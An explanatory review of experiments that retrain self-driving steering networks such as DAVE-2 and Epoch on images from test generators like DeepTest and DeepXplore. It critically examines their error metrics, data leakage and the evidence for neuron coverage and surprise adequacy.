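# Retraining Steering Networks on the Test Inputs That Make Them Fail

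## What does it mean to retrain a steering network on its own test failures?

A steering network is a neural network that takes a camera image of the road and returns a steering angle. Developers train it on recordings of people driving, so that for each image it produces roughly the angle the driver chose. Since 2017, researchers in software testing have written programs that alter road images, for example by adding fog, until such a network steers wrongly. Several of them have then added the altered images to the training data, retrained the network, and reported that it became more accurate and more robust. The type of improvement and the images it applies to vary a good deal between experiments.

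### DAVE-2 and the Udacity recordings

Many of the networks in these experiments descend from DAVE-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) built at NVIDIA and described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. DAVE-2 takes images from a single front-facing camera and has nine layers. One layer rescales the pixel values, five convolutional layers slide small filters across the image to pick out visual features, and three more combine those features into one number, the steering command. The NVIDIA team wrote the command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because a straight path has an infinite radius, whose inverse is zero.

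The network has about 250,000 adjustable weights, which is tiny by present standards, and nobody programmed it to look for lane markings. Its training signal was what human drivers did with the wheel over about 72 hours of recorded driving. (The team also added shifted images, as if the car had strayed from its lane, with labels that steer it back; without examples of recovery the car slowly drifts off the road.) Training adjusts the weights in small steps so as to reduce the mean squared error, or MSE:

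$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{\theta}_i-\theta_i)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the angle the human driver chose for image $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle the network predicts. Squaring makes one error of four degrees count as much as sixteen errors of one degree. Some papers give the square root (RMSE) instead, which has the same units as the angle.

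Most of the later experiments use recordings that Udacity, an online education company, released for a public competition to predict steering angles. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, describe the training set as five drives, whose listed lengths total about 28 minutes. Nearly half of that time is on a winding two-lane road with heavy shadows, and much of the rest is on divided highway. The drives contain about 101,400 images, or about twenty a second from each of three cameras, so neighbouring images are nearly identical. A separate test set holds about 5,600 more. Udacity's *Challenges 2 & 3*, the release note for the training recordings, warns that the left and centre cameras were accidentally swapped, which matters to anyone who trains on the centre image alone.

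*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists the weather in both of its Udacity recordings as sunshine. A network that has learned to steer from such data has seen little or no fog, so it will probably steer worse in fog.

Steering errors from different papers are hard to compare. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the test generator DeepTest, divide the angle by its maximum of 25 degrees to scale it between −1 and 1. They report an MSE between 0.05 and 0.10 for the three competition networks they tested. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, trained three variants of DAVE-2 on Udacity data and report accuracies above 99.9%, where accuracy is one minus the MSE, so their MSE is below 0.001. A gap of that size between broadly similar networks almost certainly reflects different scales or different test images. A low error can also make a poor network look good. Du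 and colleagues trained DAVE-2's architecture several ways, and the worst version, with an RMSE of 0.19 against 0.09 for the best, did little better than a network that always steers straight ahead.

### What counts as a failure

A test generator is a program that produces altered images in search of ones on which the network goes wrong, and it needs some way to tell wrong from right. For most software a tester checks the output against a specification, but nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every possible picture of a road. The way round this is a metamorphic relation, a rule that links the outputs for two related inputs. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with the sine function: a tester who does not know the sine of some number $i$ still knows that $\sin(-i)=-\sin(i)$, and can check a program against that. For steering, the corresponding rule is

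$$N(\tau(x)) = N(x)$$

where $N$ is the network, $x$ is an original road image (the seed) and $\tau$ is a transformation such as added fog. Fog does not move the road, so the angle should not move either.

Exact equality is too strict, since a car can safely tolerate small differences. Zhang and colleagues count a failure only when the two predictions differ by more than a fixed number of degrees. Tian and colleagues set the tolerance another way:

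$$(\hat{\theta}_i-\theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$$

The left side is the squared difference between the human driver's angle for the seed and the network's prediction on the altered image. The right side is the network's MSE on the original images, multiplied by a factor λ that the tester chooses. If that MSE is 0.01 and λ is 5, the altered image counts as a failure only when the prediction misses the driver's angle by more than $\sqrt{0.05}$, which is about 0.22 on the scaled range, or 5.6 degrees.

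The tolerance widens with the network's own error, so a network that steers badly on clean images gets an easier test than one that steers well. The test also compares the network's output with the driver's angle, not with its own prediction on the seed image, so an image can count as a failure partly because of an error that was there before the fog was added. The number of failures depends heavily on λ. For fog, DeepTest flagged 9,018 images across the three networks at λ = 1, 4,448 at λ = 5 and 2,801 at λ = 10. Rambo, a competition entry that merges three smaller networks, accounted for 4,112 of the 4,448.

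The metamorphic relation judges an image once it exists. To decide which images to make in the first place, many generators use neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. For a set of test inputs $T$ and a network with neurons $N$,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for at least one}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

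where $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ is a threshold. (The formula as printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" inputs, but the accompanying text makes clear that one is enough.) Pei and colleagues wanted a replacement for code coverage because the older measure is useless here. Ten random Udacity images ran every line of code behind their three steering networks, yet at a threshold of 0.75 they activated under 4% of the neurons.

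DeepTest uses an activation threshold of 0.2 and searches greedily. It applies two transformations to a seed image, one on top of the other, keeps the result if it activates neurons that no earlier image had activated, and tries those transformations again. Coverage measures only which neurons activate, not whether the resulting steering angle is good, so a generator still needs the metamorphic relation to find failures.

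### One foggy image through the loop

Suppose the seed shows a gentle left bend where the driver steered 3 degrees left, and the network predicts 4 degrees left. The generator adds fog, and the prediction changes to 8 degrees right. This is 11 degrees from the driver's angle, or 0.44 on the scaled range. The squared error is 0.19, more than the 0.05 allowed in the example above, so the foggy picture is a failure-inducing input.

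The picture needs a label before anyone can train on it. The simplest choice is to reuse the seed's angle, 3 degrees left. This relies on the same assumption used to call the prediction a failure, that altering the picture shouldn't change the correct steering angle. The assumption is reasonable for fog but much less so for a transformation that shifts the whole view sideways, since the car then appears to be somewhere else in the lane. Pei and colleagues instead take labels from a majority vote among several networks, though they retrained only classifiers of handwritten digits, not their steering networks.

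The developer then adds the labelled picture to the training data along with many others, because one more image among a hundred thousand would have little effect. The developer can train a new network on the enlarged set or fine-tune the existing one, which means briefly continuing its training from its current weights. Either way, training pushes the network's answer on this picture from 8 degrees right towards 3 degrees left.

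The last step is to test the network again on images that were not used in training, since otherwise the test measures little more than memory. Tian and colleagues, for instance, retrained on a random two-thirds of their foggy and rainy images, and the error fell on both the remaining third and clean images. Their random sample included successes as well as failures, so even this early experiment was not strictly retraining on failures.

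### The comparison with fixing a bug

Tian and colleagues compare the procedure to the cycle of finding and patching bugs in ordinary software, though they grant that it is a hard problem. The comparison holds for finding bugs but is much weaker for patching them.

A programmer fixes a bug by locating it and changing a few lines. Runs of the program that never reach those lines, or anything that depends on them, behave as before. A network has no line that contains the fog fault. Each training step adjusts all the trainable weights at once, and every later prediction, on any road in any weather, uses the adjusted weights.

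In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) show how changing one weight can have side effects in a toy network with one input and three hidden neurons. Changing the weight from 1 to 2 altered the slope of the output over one range of inputs and also moved the boundary of that range, so the altered rule now applied to inputs that had followed a different one. In their view, a good repair should be efficient, correct the known failures, correct similar inputs, and leave dissimilar inputs alone. Retraining directly targets only the known failures. According to them, it can introduce new bugs, and fine-tuning on a small set of failures carries a higher risk that the network forgets what it learned from the original data. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds that retraining doesn't guarantee that even the known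 failures are fixed.

Retraining a network on its failures can also make it fail on inputs it used to handle correctly. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) measured this in *NeuRecover*, though for image classifiers and not for steering networks. They retrained nine combinations of network and dataset with misclassified images added. Overall accuracy rose in all nine, but each retrained network also got some images wrong that the original had got right, from about 1% of them to about 11%. The worst case was a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs. Its accuracy on 10,000 test images rose from 74.6% to 76.0%, but retraining had corrected roughly 970 errors and introduced roughly 825 new ones. Some of these changes would probably occur in any second training run, with or without new images.

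In *Unleashing Generalization of End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Controllable Long Video Generation*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2024) apply a modern version of the loop to a larger driving model. They use a video generator to produce new training scenes that resemble the ones where the model failed. With generated scenes amounting to only 4% of the training set, the model's collision rate fell from 0.34 to 0.27. Like the accuracy figure above, this average cannot show how many situations the model used to handle and now gets wrong.

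Retraining can also have useful effects beyond the failures it targets. A software patch for one bug seldom fixes an unrelated one, but a network retrained on foggy images might come to rely less on crisp lane paint and so steer better at dusk too. Only measurement can show whether a given round of retraining improves or worsens steering in other conditions.

### Four things "improvement" can refer to

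A paper's claim that retraining improved a steering network may be based on any of four measurements, and a network can improve on one while getting worse on another.

Retraining most easily reduces error on images from the generator. The test uses other road pictures with the same fog filter, and a lower MSE shows that the network has learned to steer on images with that filter.

The error on clean images shows whether retraining has made the network forget what it had learned. Most driving happens in ordinary weather, so a small increase in this error can outweigh a much larger improvement on foggy images. If one image in fifty is foggy, reducing the MSE on foggy images by 0.08 lowers the overall average by only 0.0016, and an increase of 0.002 on clean images would cancel that gain.

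Error under other conditions, such as real fog, or snow and darkness that the generator never produced, is closer to what a car buyer would care about. Zhang and colleagues object that DeepTest's fog looks like a dimmed picture mixed with smoke and its rain like lines drawn over a dry scene. If they are right, a network could learn to handle both effects and still fail in real weather.

All three are offline tests, which compare predictions with recorded angles on stored images. The remaining measurement is a closed-loop test, in which the network drives, usually in a simulator, and its errors change what the camera shows next. Bojarski and colleagues tested DAVE-2 this way. Their simulator warped recorded video to match where the network had steered the car, and counted a human intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Each intervention counted as six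 seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave a score of 90% autonomy.

Offline and closed-loop results can differ widely. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested current driving models, which are far larger than DAVE-2 and plan a path instead of a single steering angle. Four leading models planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully on stored frames. When the same four drove in three simulators, their success rates were 9% to 68%, even under a more lenient rule.

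Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned a lane-keeping model on "recovery data", examples of returning to the line after a push off it, which is similar to retraining on failures. They compared it with a control model that had the same amount of extra training but no new data. Of 27 turns that the car had failed because of a deliberate push, the fine-tuned model completed 23 and the control completed 14. Without a push, the fine-tuned model did no better than the control in any of the three simulators.

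## How much did retraining cut steering error in the DeepTest experiment?

In the DeepTest experiment, retraining cut one steering network's error by a little under half on foggy and rainy images and by about a tenth on clean ones. Tian and colleagues ran the experiment as the last step of a larger testing study, presented at a software engineering conference in 2018. The experiment's design makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement.

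### Three networks, nine transformations and a search

Tian and colleagues tested three entries from the Udacity competition: Rambo, which came second, Chauffeur, which came third, and Epoch, which came sixth. They picked these because all three run on Keras, the programming library DeepTest supported. Epoch takes one frame at a time. Rambo works from differences between three consecutive frames, and Chauffeur feeds features from the previous 100 frames into a component with a memory.

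Epoch's trained weights were not public, so the DeepTest team trained their own copy from its designer's instructions. In the Towards Data Science article *CNN Model Comparison in Udacity's Driving Simulator*, the designer reports nearly 34 million weights for a model of this type, compared with about 250,000 for DAVE-2. The team's copy had an error of 0.10, somewhat worse than the published 0.08.

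DeepTest uses nine image transformations. It changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel value, and contrast by multiplying every value by a constant. It also shifts, scales, shears, rotates and blurs images, and adds fog and rain. The team made the fog and rain effects by layering Photoshop filters.

The greedy search applies two transformations to an image, one on top of the other and each at a random strength, and keeps the result if it activates new neurons. It then continues from the new image, so the alterations accumulate. After ten tries that activate no new neurons, it returns to the previous image.

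The limit of ten comes from the team's released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*. In its script for Chauffeur, one line resets the image between the two transformations, so only the second takes effect. Tian and colleagues justified using coverage as a guide by showing that it varies with the steering angle, but the rank correlation was strong only for Epoch, at 0.78, and was about −0.1 for the other two networks.

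The search does raise neuron coverage efficiently. A set of 100 seed images activated 25% of Epoch's neurons. Applying seven of the transformations one at a time, at ten strengths each, produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 41%. The guided search reached 51% with 221 images. This experiment did not test whether images with higher coverage make better training data.

At λ = 5, the tolerance setting in the earlier worked example, the team counted 6,339 failures, some of them false alarms:

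| Network | Seven simple transformations | Rain | Fog | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 152 | 650 | 201 | 89 | 1,092 |
| Epoch | 129 | 64 | 135 | 65 | 393 |
| Rambo | 49 | 27 | 4,112 | 666 | 4,854 |

Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from Rambo in fog. Epoch accounts for only 6%, yet it is the network the team retrained. They give no reason, but they had already trained Epoch themselves, which probably made it the easiest to retrain.

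### The retraining result

The team made rainy and foggy versions of the images from HMB_3, one of Udacity's recorded drives. They added a random 66% of these versions to Epoch's original training data and retrained the network. Then they ran the old and retrained networks on the remaining 34% and on the clean originals of those images.

| Test images | Error before | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
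| Clean | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |

The reduction is the drop divided by the starting error, so for rain it is

$$\frac{0.13-0.07}{0.13}\approx 0.46$$

DeepTest's headline result is that retraining can improve accuracy by "up to 46%". That figure is a reduction in steering error, not a rise in accuracy, and it comes from the test set with the largest reduction of the three.

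Rounding matters with errors this small. An error printed as 0.13 could be anything from 0.125 to 0.135, so the true reduction is between about 40% and 52% for rain and between about 40% and 49% for fog. Error on the clean images could have fallen by as much as 19% or not at all.

### MSE or its square root?

Tian and colleagues label these errors MSE, but they are almost certainly root mean squared errors. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) gives Udacity's published RMSE for Chauffeur as 0.058. The DeepTest paper reports Chauffeur's "MSE" as 0.06, which is the same number rounded. Its true MSE would be 0.058 squared, or about 0.003.

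The released code also supports this. Its evaluation scripts average the squared errors, take the square root, and print the result with the label "mse". The code has no script for the retraining experiment, so the evidence there is less direct. But Epoch's starting error on clean images is 0.10 in both the retraining table and the paper's table of network accuracies, which suggests that the two tables use the same metric.

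The steering error in degrees depends heavily on whether the paper's figures are MSE or RMSE. On the paper's scale, 1 means 25 degrees, so multiplying an RMSE by 25 gives degrees, but an MSE needs a square root first.

| Test images | Typical error if the figures are MSE | Typical error if they are RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.9° → 7.5° | 2.5° → 2.25° |
| Fog | 10.6° → 7.9° | 4.5° → 2.5° |
| Rain | 9.0° → 6.6° | 3.25° → 1.75° |

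Ul Haq and colleagues calculate that a steady error of 2.5 degrees takes a car travelling at 30 km/h about a metre from the lane centre in 2.7 seconds, so a network that was typically off by 7.9 degrees would be close to useless.

The percentage reductions also depend on whether the reported figures are MSE or root errors. If they are root errors, they fell by 44% in fog, 46% in rain and 10% on clean images, while the squared error that training minimises fell by 69%, 71% and 19%. The squared-error reductions would be the ones to compare with a paper that reports true MSE.

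Whether 0.10 is the MSE or its square root also affects what counted as a failure. If it is the MSE, then with λ = 5 an altered image fails only when Epoch's steering angle differs from the driver's by more than 17.7 degrees, out of a maximum of 25. If it is the root, the correct limit is 5.6 degrees. Tian and colleagues do not say which number they put into the formula. If they used 0.10 as it stands, the wide limit would help explain why Epoch had so few failures.

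The 25-degree scale is doubtful. Ul Haq and colleagues took it from DeepTest and could not find the unit stated anywhere else. The released code compares predictions directly with a recorded field named "steering_wheel_angle", without dividing by 25. *SteeringReport*, a Robot Operating System message format, has a field with the same name, measured in radians at the steering wheel. It is part of *dbw_ford_msgs*, a package for the Lincoln MKZ.

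The matching names are good evidence, but not proof, that Udacity's car recorded its data in this format. If it did, an RMSE of 0.10 is 0.10 radians, or 5.7 degrees, of steering-wheel movement. The steering wheel turns roughly 15 times as far as the front wheels, so the error at the front wheels would be under half a degree. The percentage reductions are safer to quote because they are the same in degrees and radians.

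### Mostly images the network already handled

The experiment tests adding rain and fog to the training data more than it tests retraining on failures, because the network's steering error was probably already within tolerance on most of the randomly sampled retraining images. Rambo failed on 4,112 foggy images, so the team must have made at least that many. If Epoch received the same images, its 135 failures are at most about 3% of them.

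The coverage-guided search did not supply any of the retraining images either, because it uses the seven simple transformations and never adds rain or fog. The experiment was ordinary data augmentation with those two weather effects, and a developer with the same filters and recorded drive could have run it without the search, the coverage measure or the failure rule.

### Neighbouring frames in the training and test sets

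The test images used the same rain and fog filters as the training images, so we can't tell from them whether Epoch would handle any other kind of fog. Both sets also came from the same drive. ARiSE-Lab's script reads HMB_3 in order and saves every frame from the centre camera while the car is moving above a minimum speed, at about 20 frames a second. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 70 centimetres between frames, and the driver's steering angle barely changes.

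A random split scatters these near-duplicates across both sets. Tian and colleagues do not say whether they altered every frame, though Rambo's thousands of failures in fog suggest long runs of video. If they did, and sampled images one by one, a foggy test image would have at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set, also in fog, with probability

$$1-0.34^2\approx 0.88$$

The team may have sampled the rainy and foggy versions separately. If so, 66% of the foggy test images had a rainy version of the same frame in the training set, with the same steering angle.

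Other researchers had noticed the problem by then. *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* (2017) criticises earlier work on comma.ai's driving dataset, a different one, for holding out random 5% chunks of each video. It argues that the resulting overlap made steering prediction much easier. Holding out single frames is worse than holding out chunks, because the middle of a chunk is at least some distance from the nearest training image.

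HMB_3 was probably also a new road for Epoch. The released code lists it as a test dataset, and the team had trained Epoch on a separate set of recordings. If so, retraining exposed the network to a new drive as well as to rain and fog, and the test images came from that same drive. Part of the improvement, including some of the small gain on clean images, could come from familiarity with the road.

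The retrained network had a lower error on rainy images (0.07) than on clean ones (0.09), which fits this explanation because drawing rain over a road cannot make it easier to read. The training set contained rainy frames from HMB_3 but apparently no clean ones, so the network may have learned parts of that drive in their rainy form. The pattern doesn't hold for fog, where the error (0.10) was slightly higher than on clean images. Keeping the whole drive, or at least several continuous minutes of it, out of training would have removed the doubt.

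### One network and no control arm

Tian and colleagues compared one network before and after retraining, with no control arm, so the extra training itself may account for some of the gain. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a control model completed 14 of 27 previously failed turns after extra training with no new data. Tian and colleagues' copy of Epoch also started out worse than the published version, so it might have improved with more training on any data. Even after retraining, its clean error was 0.09, above the published 0.08, although the test images may have differed.

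Three more training runs would have largely separated the causes of the drop in error. One would train Epoch for longer on its original data alone. Another would add the clean HMB_3 images, to measure how much the new road helped. The last would put rain and fog on the original training drives and test on HMB_3, so that the network had to handle the filters on a road it had never seen.

The team also did not report how much its results varied across repeated runs, and steering errors can vary considerably for reasons unrelated to the method under study. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the published Chauffeur network on Udacity's test images and got an RMSE of 0.092, compared with the 0.058 that Udacity reported. They attributed the difference to different versions of the software libraries. That difference, 0.034, is more than three times Epoch's 0.01 improvement on clean images. A comparison within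 one laboratory avoids differences in software versions, but randomness in training could still plausibly change an error by 0.01.

Steering error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 on rain. These drops are probably too large to be chance, and a network usually does better on a filter after training on it. It is unknown how much of the gain would remain on another road. The gain on clean images is too small to count as an improvement, though it is some evidence that retraining did no obvious harm there.

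Later researchers have reused other parts of DeepTest more readily than its retraining step. Ul Haq and colleagues adopted its steering scale and tested Chauffeur again, but they were comparing stored-image tests with simulated driving and did not retrain any network. ARiSE-Lab's scripts let others repeat the accuracy measurements and the guided search. To repeat the retraining, they would have to choose how many passes to make over the data and whether to start from Epoch's existing weights, because neither the paper nor the scripts specify these details.

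## Does it matter which test images are used for retraining?

Testing usually finds many failures. When Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 seed images for each of their three steering networks, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 altered images on which the networks disagreed. A developer who wants to retrain therefore has to decide which images to use. The DeepTest team took a random sample, but other researchers have proposed rules for picking the most useful images.

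Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, retrained the steering network DAVE-2 on images chosen by how unfamiliar they were to the network. Retraining greatly reduced the error on altered images, but the choice of images made almost no difference.

### Scoring an image by its surprise

Neuron coverage describes a set of images and gives little information about any single one. A neuron counts as activated whether its output is just over the threshold or far beyond anything it produced in training. Kim and colleagues developed surprise adequacy to score individual images. It measures how much a network's response to an image differs from its responses to the training images.

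For steering they used a version called likelihood-based surprise. To compute it, they run every training image through the network and record the outputs of the neurons in one chosen layer. The resulting list of numbers is the image's activation trace. They drop neurons whose output hardly varies from one training image to the next, because those neurons carry little information. Then they estimate how densely the training traces fill each region of the space of possible traces, by placing a bell-shaped bump on every training trace and averaging the bumps:

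$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i\in T}K_H\big(\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_i)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the training set, $\alpha(x)$ is the activation trace of a new image $x$, and $K_H$ is the bump, a normal distribution whose width $H$ sets. The density $\hat f(x)$ is high when the new trace lies close to many training traces. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the density:

$$\mathrm{LSA}(x)=-\log \hat f(x)$$

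Suppose the layer has one neuron, the network has three training images with outputs 1, 2 and 3, and the bumps have a standard deviation of 1. A new image with output 2 is in the middle of the training data. Its density is 0.29 and its surprise is 1.2. An image with output 6 has a density of 0.0015 and a surprise of 6.5.

Kim and colleagues also devised a distance-based version, which compares an image's distance from its own class with the distance between classes. Steering prediction has no classes, so they used that version only for image classifiers.

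The score depends on which layer is used to compute it. In their other measurements on DAVE-2, Kim and colleagues used an early convolutional layer, and early layers respond mostly to simple features such as edges and brightness. If they used the same layer for retraining, a high score probably means that a picture looks odd, but the road in it may not call for unusual steering.

### Four ranges of surprise and DAVE-2

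Kim and colleagues started from a trained DAVE-2 released by Pei and colleagues, which had an MSE of 0.09 on clean Udacity images. They used DeepXplore to alter images in three ways: adding one black rectangle, adding several, or changing the lighting. DeepXplore searches for images on which DAVE-2 and two variants of it disagree. Each image therefore exposed an error in at least one of the three networks, though not necessarily in the one Kim and colleagues retrained.

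They capped surprise at 150 and defined four overlapping ranges, which all start at 0 and end at 37.5, 75, 112.5 or 150. From each range they drew 100 images at random and trained the network on them for five more epochs (passes over the data). They measured the MSE on the full set of altered images of that kind. They ran each retraining 20 times, and the table gives the average MSE, with the standard deviation across runs after the ±.

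| Retraining images | One rectangle | Several rectangles | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | 0.4212 | 0.0964 | 0.3822 |
| Surprise up to 37.5 | 0.0586 ± 0.0142 | 0.0539 ± 0.0003 | 0.0573 ± 0.0057 |
| Surprise up to 75 | 0.0540 ± 0.0012 | 0.0562 ± 0.0060 | 0.0560 ± 0.0042 |
| Surprise up to 112.5 | 0.0554 ± 0.0041 | 0.0544 ± 0.0009 | 0.0570 ± 0.0133 |
| Surprise up to 150 | 0.0553 ± 0.0028 | 0.0561 ± 0.0042 | 0.0601 ± 0.0111 |

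Retraining cut the MSE on images with one rectangle by at least 0.36, regardless of which range the retraining images came from. The largest difference between ranges in any column is 0.0046, about one-eightieth of that reduction.

Most of the gaps are also small compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviation for the narrowest range in the first column is three times the 0.0046 gap between it and the next narrowest. Even with results averaged over 20 runs, that gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance can easily produce. Two gaps in the second column exceed two standard errors, and the narrowest range did better in both, but one or two gaps of that size are unsurprising among the table's 18 possible comparisons.

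Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining is more effective when the images are sampled from wider ranges of surprise. For DAVE-2, the widest range never gave the lowest error, and for lighting it gave the highest. Their conclusion rests on image classifiers, where the widest range was best in 13 of 20 combinations of classifier, attack and surprise measure, compared with about five expected by chance. Some of the differences are large. On CIFAR-10 photographs with small pixel changes designed to fool the network, accuracy after retraining was 34% with the narrowest range of likelihood-based surprise and 46% with the widest, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. The DAVE-2 results neither support nor contradict the conclusion, because if all four ranges were equally good, the widest would still be best in none of the three comparisons about 42% of the time.

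The headline improvement of "up to 77.5%" was also measured on a classifier. The network retrained on the narrowest range classified 15.6% of altered digits correctly, and the one retrained on the widest range classified 27.7% correctly, still misreading almost three-quarters of them.

The classifier result is weaker support for choosing images by surprise than it first appears. The widest range contains every generated image up to the cap, and Kim and colleagues drew from it at random, which is roughly the same as drawing at random from everything the generator made. Their experiment shows that a classifier does worse when a developer leaves out the more surprising images, but it cannot show that choosing images by surprise score beats choosing them at random.

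### How much DAVE-2 really improved

The test set included the 100 images used for retraining, so the size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. If the test set held 700 images of each kind, the number Kim and colleagues generated for an earlier experiment, one test image in seven was a training image. That overlap cannot explain the fall in error from 0.42 to 0.055, because even if the network had memorised all 100 images perfectly, its error on the other 600 would be only about 0.064.

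Kim and colleagues also reported the lowest MSE, apparently the best value each run reached during its five epochs. This makes the results look slightly better than they would be in practice, because a developer would need a separate set of images to know when to stop training.

A more important gap is that Kim and colleagues did not report the error on clean images after retraining, which was 0.09 before. They appear to have retrained on the 100 altered images alone, the kind of fine-tuning that Sotoudeh and Thakur warn can make a network forget. The network may have become much better on pictures with black rectangles and worse on ordinary roads.

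Another puzzle is that all twelve averages fall between 0.054 and 0.060, although the starting errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.42. Before retraining, the network's error on images with several rectangles was 0.0964, close to its error of 0.09 on clean images. Retraining still reduced it to about 0.055, so something other than learning to ignore rectangles must have contributed.

The answer depends on whether the figures are true MSEs or, as is likely for DeepTest, mislabelled square roots. If they are true MSEs on the same scale as other Udacity results, the typical error after retraining is about √0.055, or 0.23. That is worse than the 0.19 of Du and colleagues' poorest network, which barely improved on steering straight ahead. Retraining may then have taught DAVE-2 little more than to avoid extreme angles, which would explain why the results are so similar whichever images it trained on. If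 the figures are square roots, the retrained network steered more accurately on pictures with parts blacked out than the original did on clean ones, probably because the altered images came from easier stretches of road than the clean test images. Reporting the error of a network that always steers straight on the same pictures would have settled much of this.

### Does higher neuron coverage give better training images?

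Neuron coverage, the older guide, leaves little room to tell sets of images apart on DAVE-2. Kim and colleagues found that Udacity's 5,614 clean test images already activated 79.6% of its neurons. Adding 2,100 DeepXplore images raised this to only 83.1%, although the network's error on two of the three kinds of added image was more than four times its clean error. (The share of surprise levels covered rose from 30% to 76% over the same images, so surprise is at least the more sensitive measure.)

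The experiments that retrained networks to test whether coverage helps all used image classifiers or an object detector, so they apply to steering only by analogy. In an early one, Pei and colleagues trained three small networks on 60,000 handwritten digits, then added 100 new images and trained for five more epochs. The new images came from DeepXplore, from random selection, or from an adversarial attack, which makes small pixel changes calculated to fool the network. The DeepXplore images improved average accuracy by 1 to 3% more than the others.

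This result favours training on failures over training on randomly chosen digits, but it does not isolate the effect of neuron coverage. DeepXplore's images activate different neurons from random ones, but they also differ in lighting and make the networks disagree. Its search also gave coverage a weight of only 0.1 relative to disagreement.

Pei and colleagues compared searches with and without the coverage goal, using 2,000 digits as seeds. In three trials, the coverage goal reduced the number of failures found by 10% to 14% and raised diversity by 7% to 30%. They measured diversity as the average pixel difference between each altered image and its seed, so a higher figure may only mean heavier alteration. They did not retrain a network on each set of images, which would have shown whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

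Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the effect across many networks. They trained 25 classifiers on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on the successful images from each attack, giving 75 retrained networks. For each one they recorded how much the attack images had raised coverage and how much retraining had raised robustness. Their main measure of robustness estimates the smallest change to an image that could change its classification.

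They then ranked the networks by gain in coverage and by gain in robustness, and compared the two orders. If coverage were a good guide to robustness, the orders would be similar. Dong and colleagues tried eight coverage criteria, including surprise, and the only significant relationship they found was negative.

Comparing different networks in this way can miss a real effect. The 75 networks differ in design as well as in coverage, and Dong and colleagues found that the correlations varied with the design. A benefit within one type of network could therefore disappear in the average. Their robustness measures also concern tiny, deliberate pixel changes, which are very different from fog or a black rectangle.

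A more direct test is to retrain the same network on two sets of failures that differ only in whether they raise coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, using classifiers of digits, house numbers, everyday photographs and satellite images. They used DeepHunter to generate images through random changes such as rotation, blur and brightness shifts, and kept only those the network misclassified. They sorted these failures by whether they activated new neurons, retrained on each kind over several rounds, and compared the resulting networks on 11 measures of robustness.

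None of the 11 differences was statistically significant. The p-values, which give the chance of a difference at least that large if the two kinds of image were equally useful, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487. Yang and colleagues published these p-values without the sizes of the differences, so they could have missed a small benefit. They also found that retraining on generated images reduced accuracy on clean images.

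Raising neuron coverage may even make the generated images worse. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, found that pushing a generator towards higher coverage exposed fewer defects and produced less natural images. They studied test generation and did not retrain any networks, but unnatural images are probably poor training data for a network that will steer on real roads.

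### Retraining a person detector with and without coverage

Detecting people in street scenes is closer to driving than classifying digits is. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) retrained YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, to find people in photographs of crowds. They counted an altered photograph as a failure when the detector's score on it was at most 60% of its score on the original, or 30% in a stricter version. For some networks, they also required the altered photograph to activate more neurons than the original.

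The coverage requirement can only remove failures from the set, so the experiment tests whether the remaining failures are good enough to make up for there being fewer of them. Pavlitskaya and colleagues produced failures with everyday changes, such as contrast and cropping, and with an adversarial attack. For each method, they trained eight networks with a coverage requirement and two without. The table shows the average improvement over the original detector, as a percentage of the original detector's score.

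| Test images | Everyday changes, with coverage | Everyday changes, no coverage | Attack images, with coverage | Attack images, no coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26.3 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| Corrupted (noise, blur, weather) | 36.7 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 36.4 |
| Adversarial | 60.3 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 67.2 |

Dropping the coverage requirement gave a slightly larger improvement in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are too small to show that coverage does harm. The two networks retrained on everyday changes without coverage differed only in how severe a failure had to be to count, yet they improved by 58% and 69% on adversarial images. A three-point gap between averages means little given that spread.

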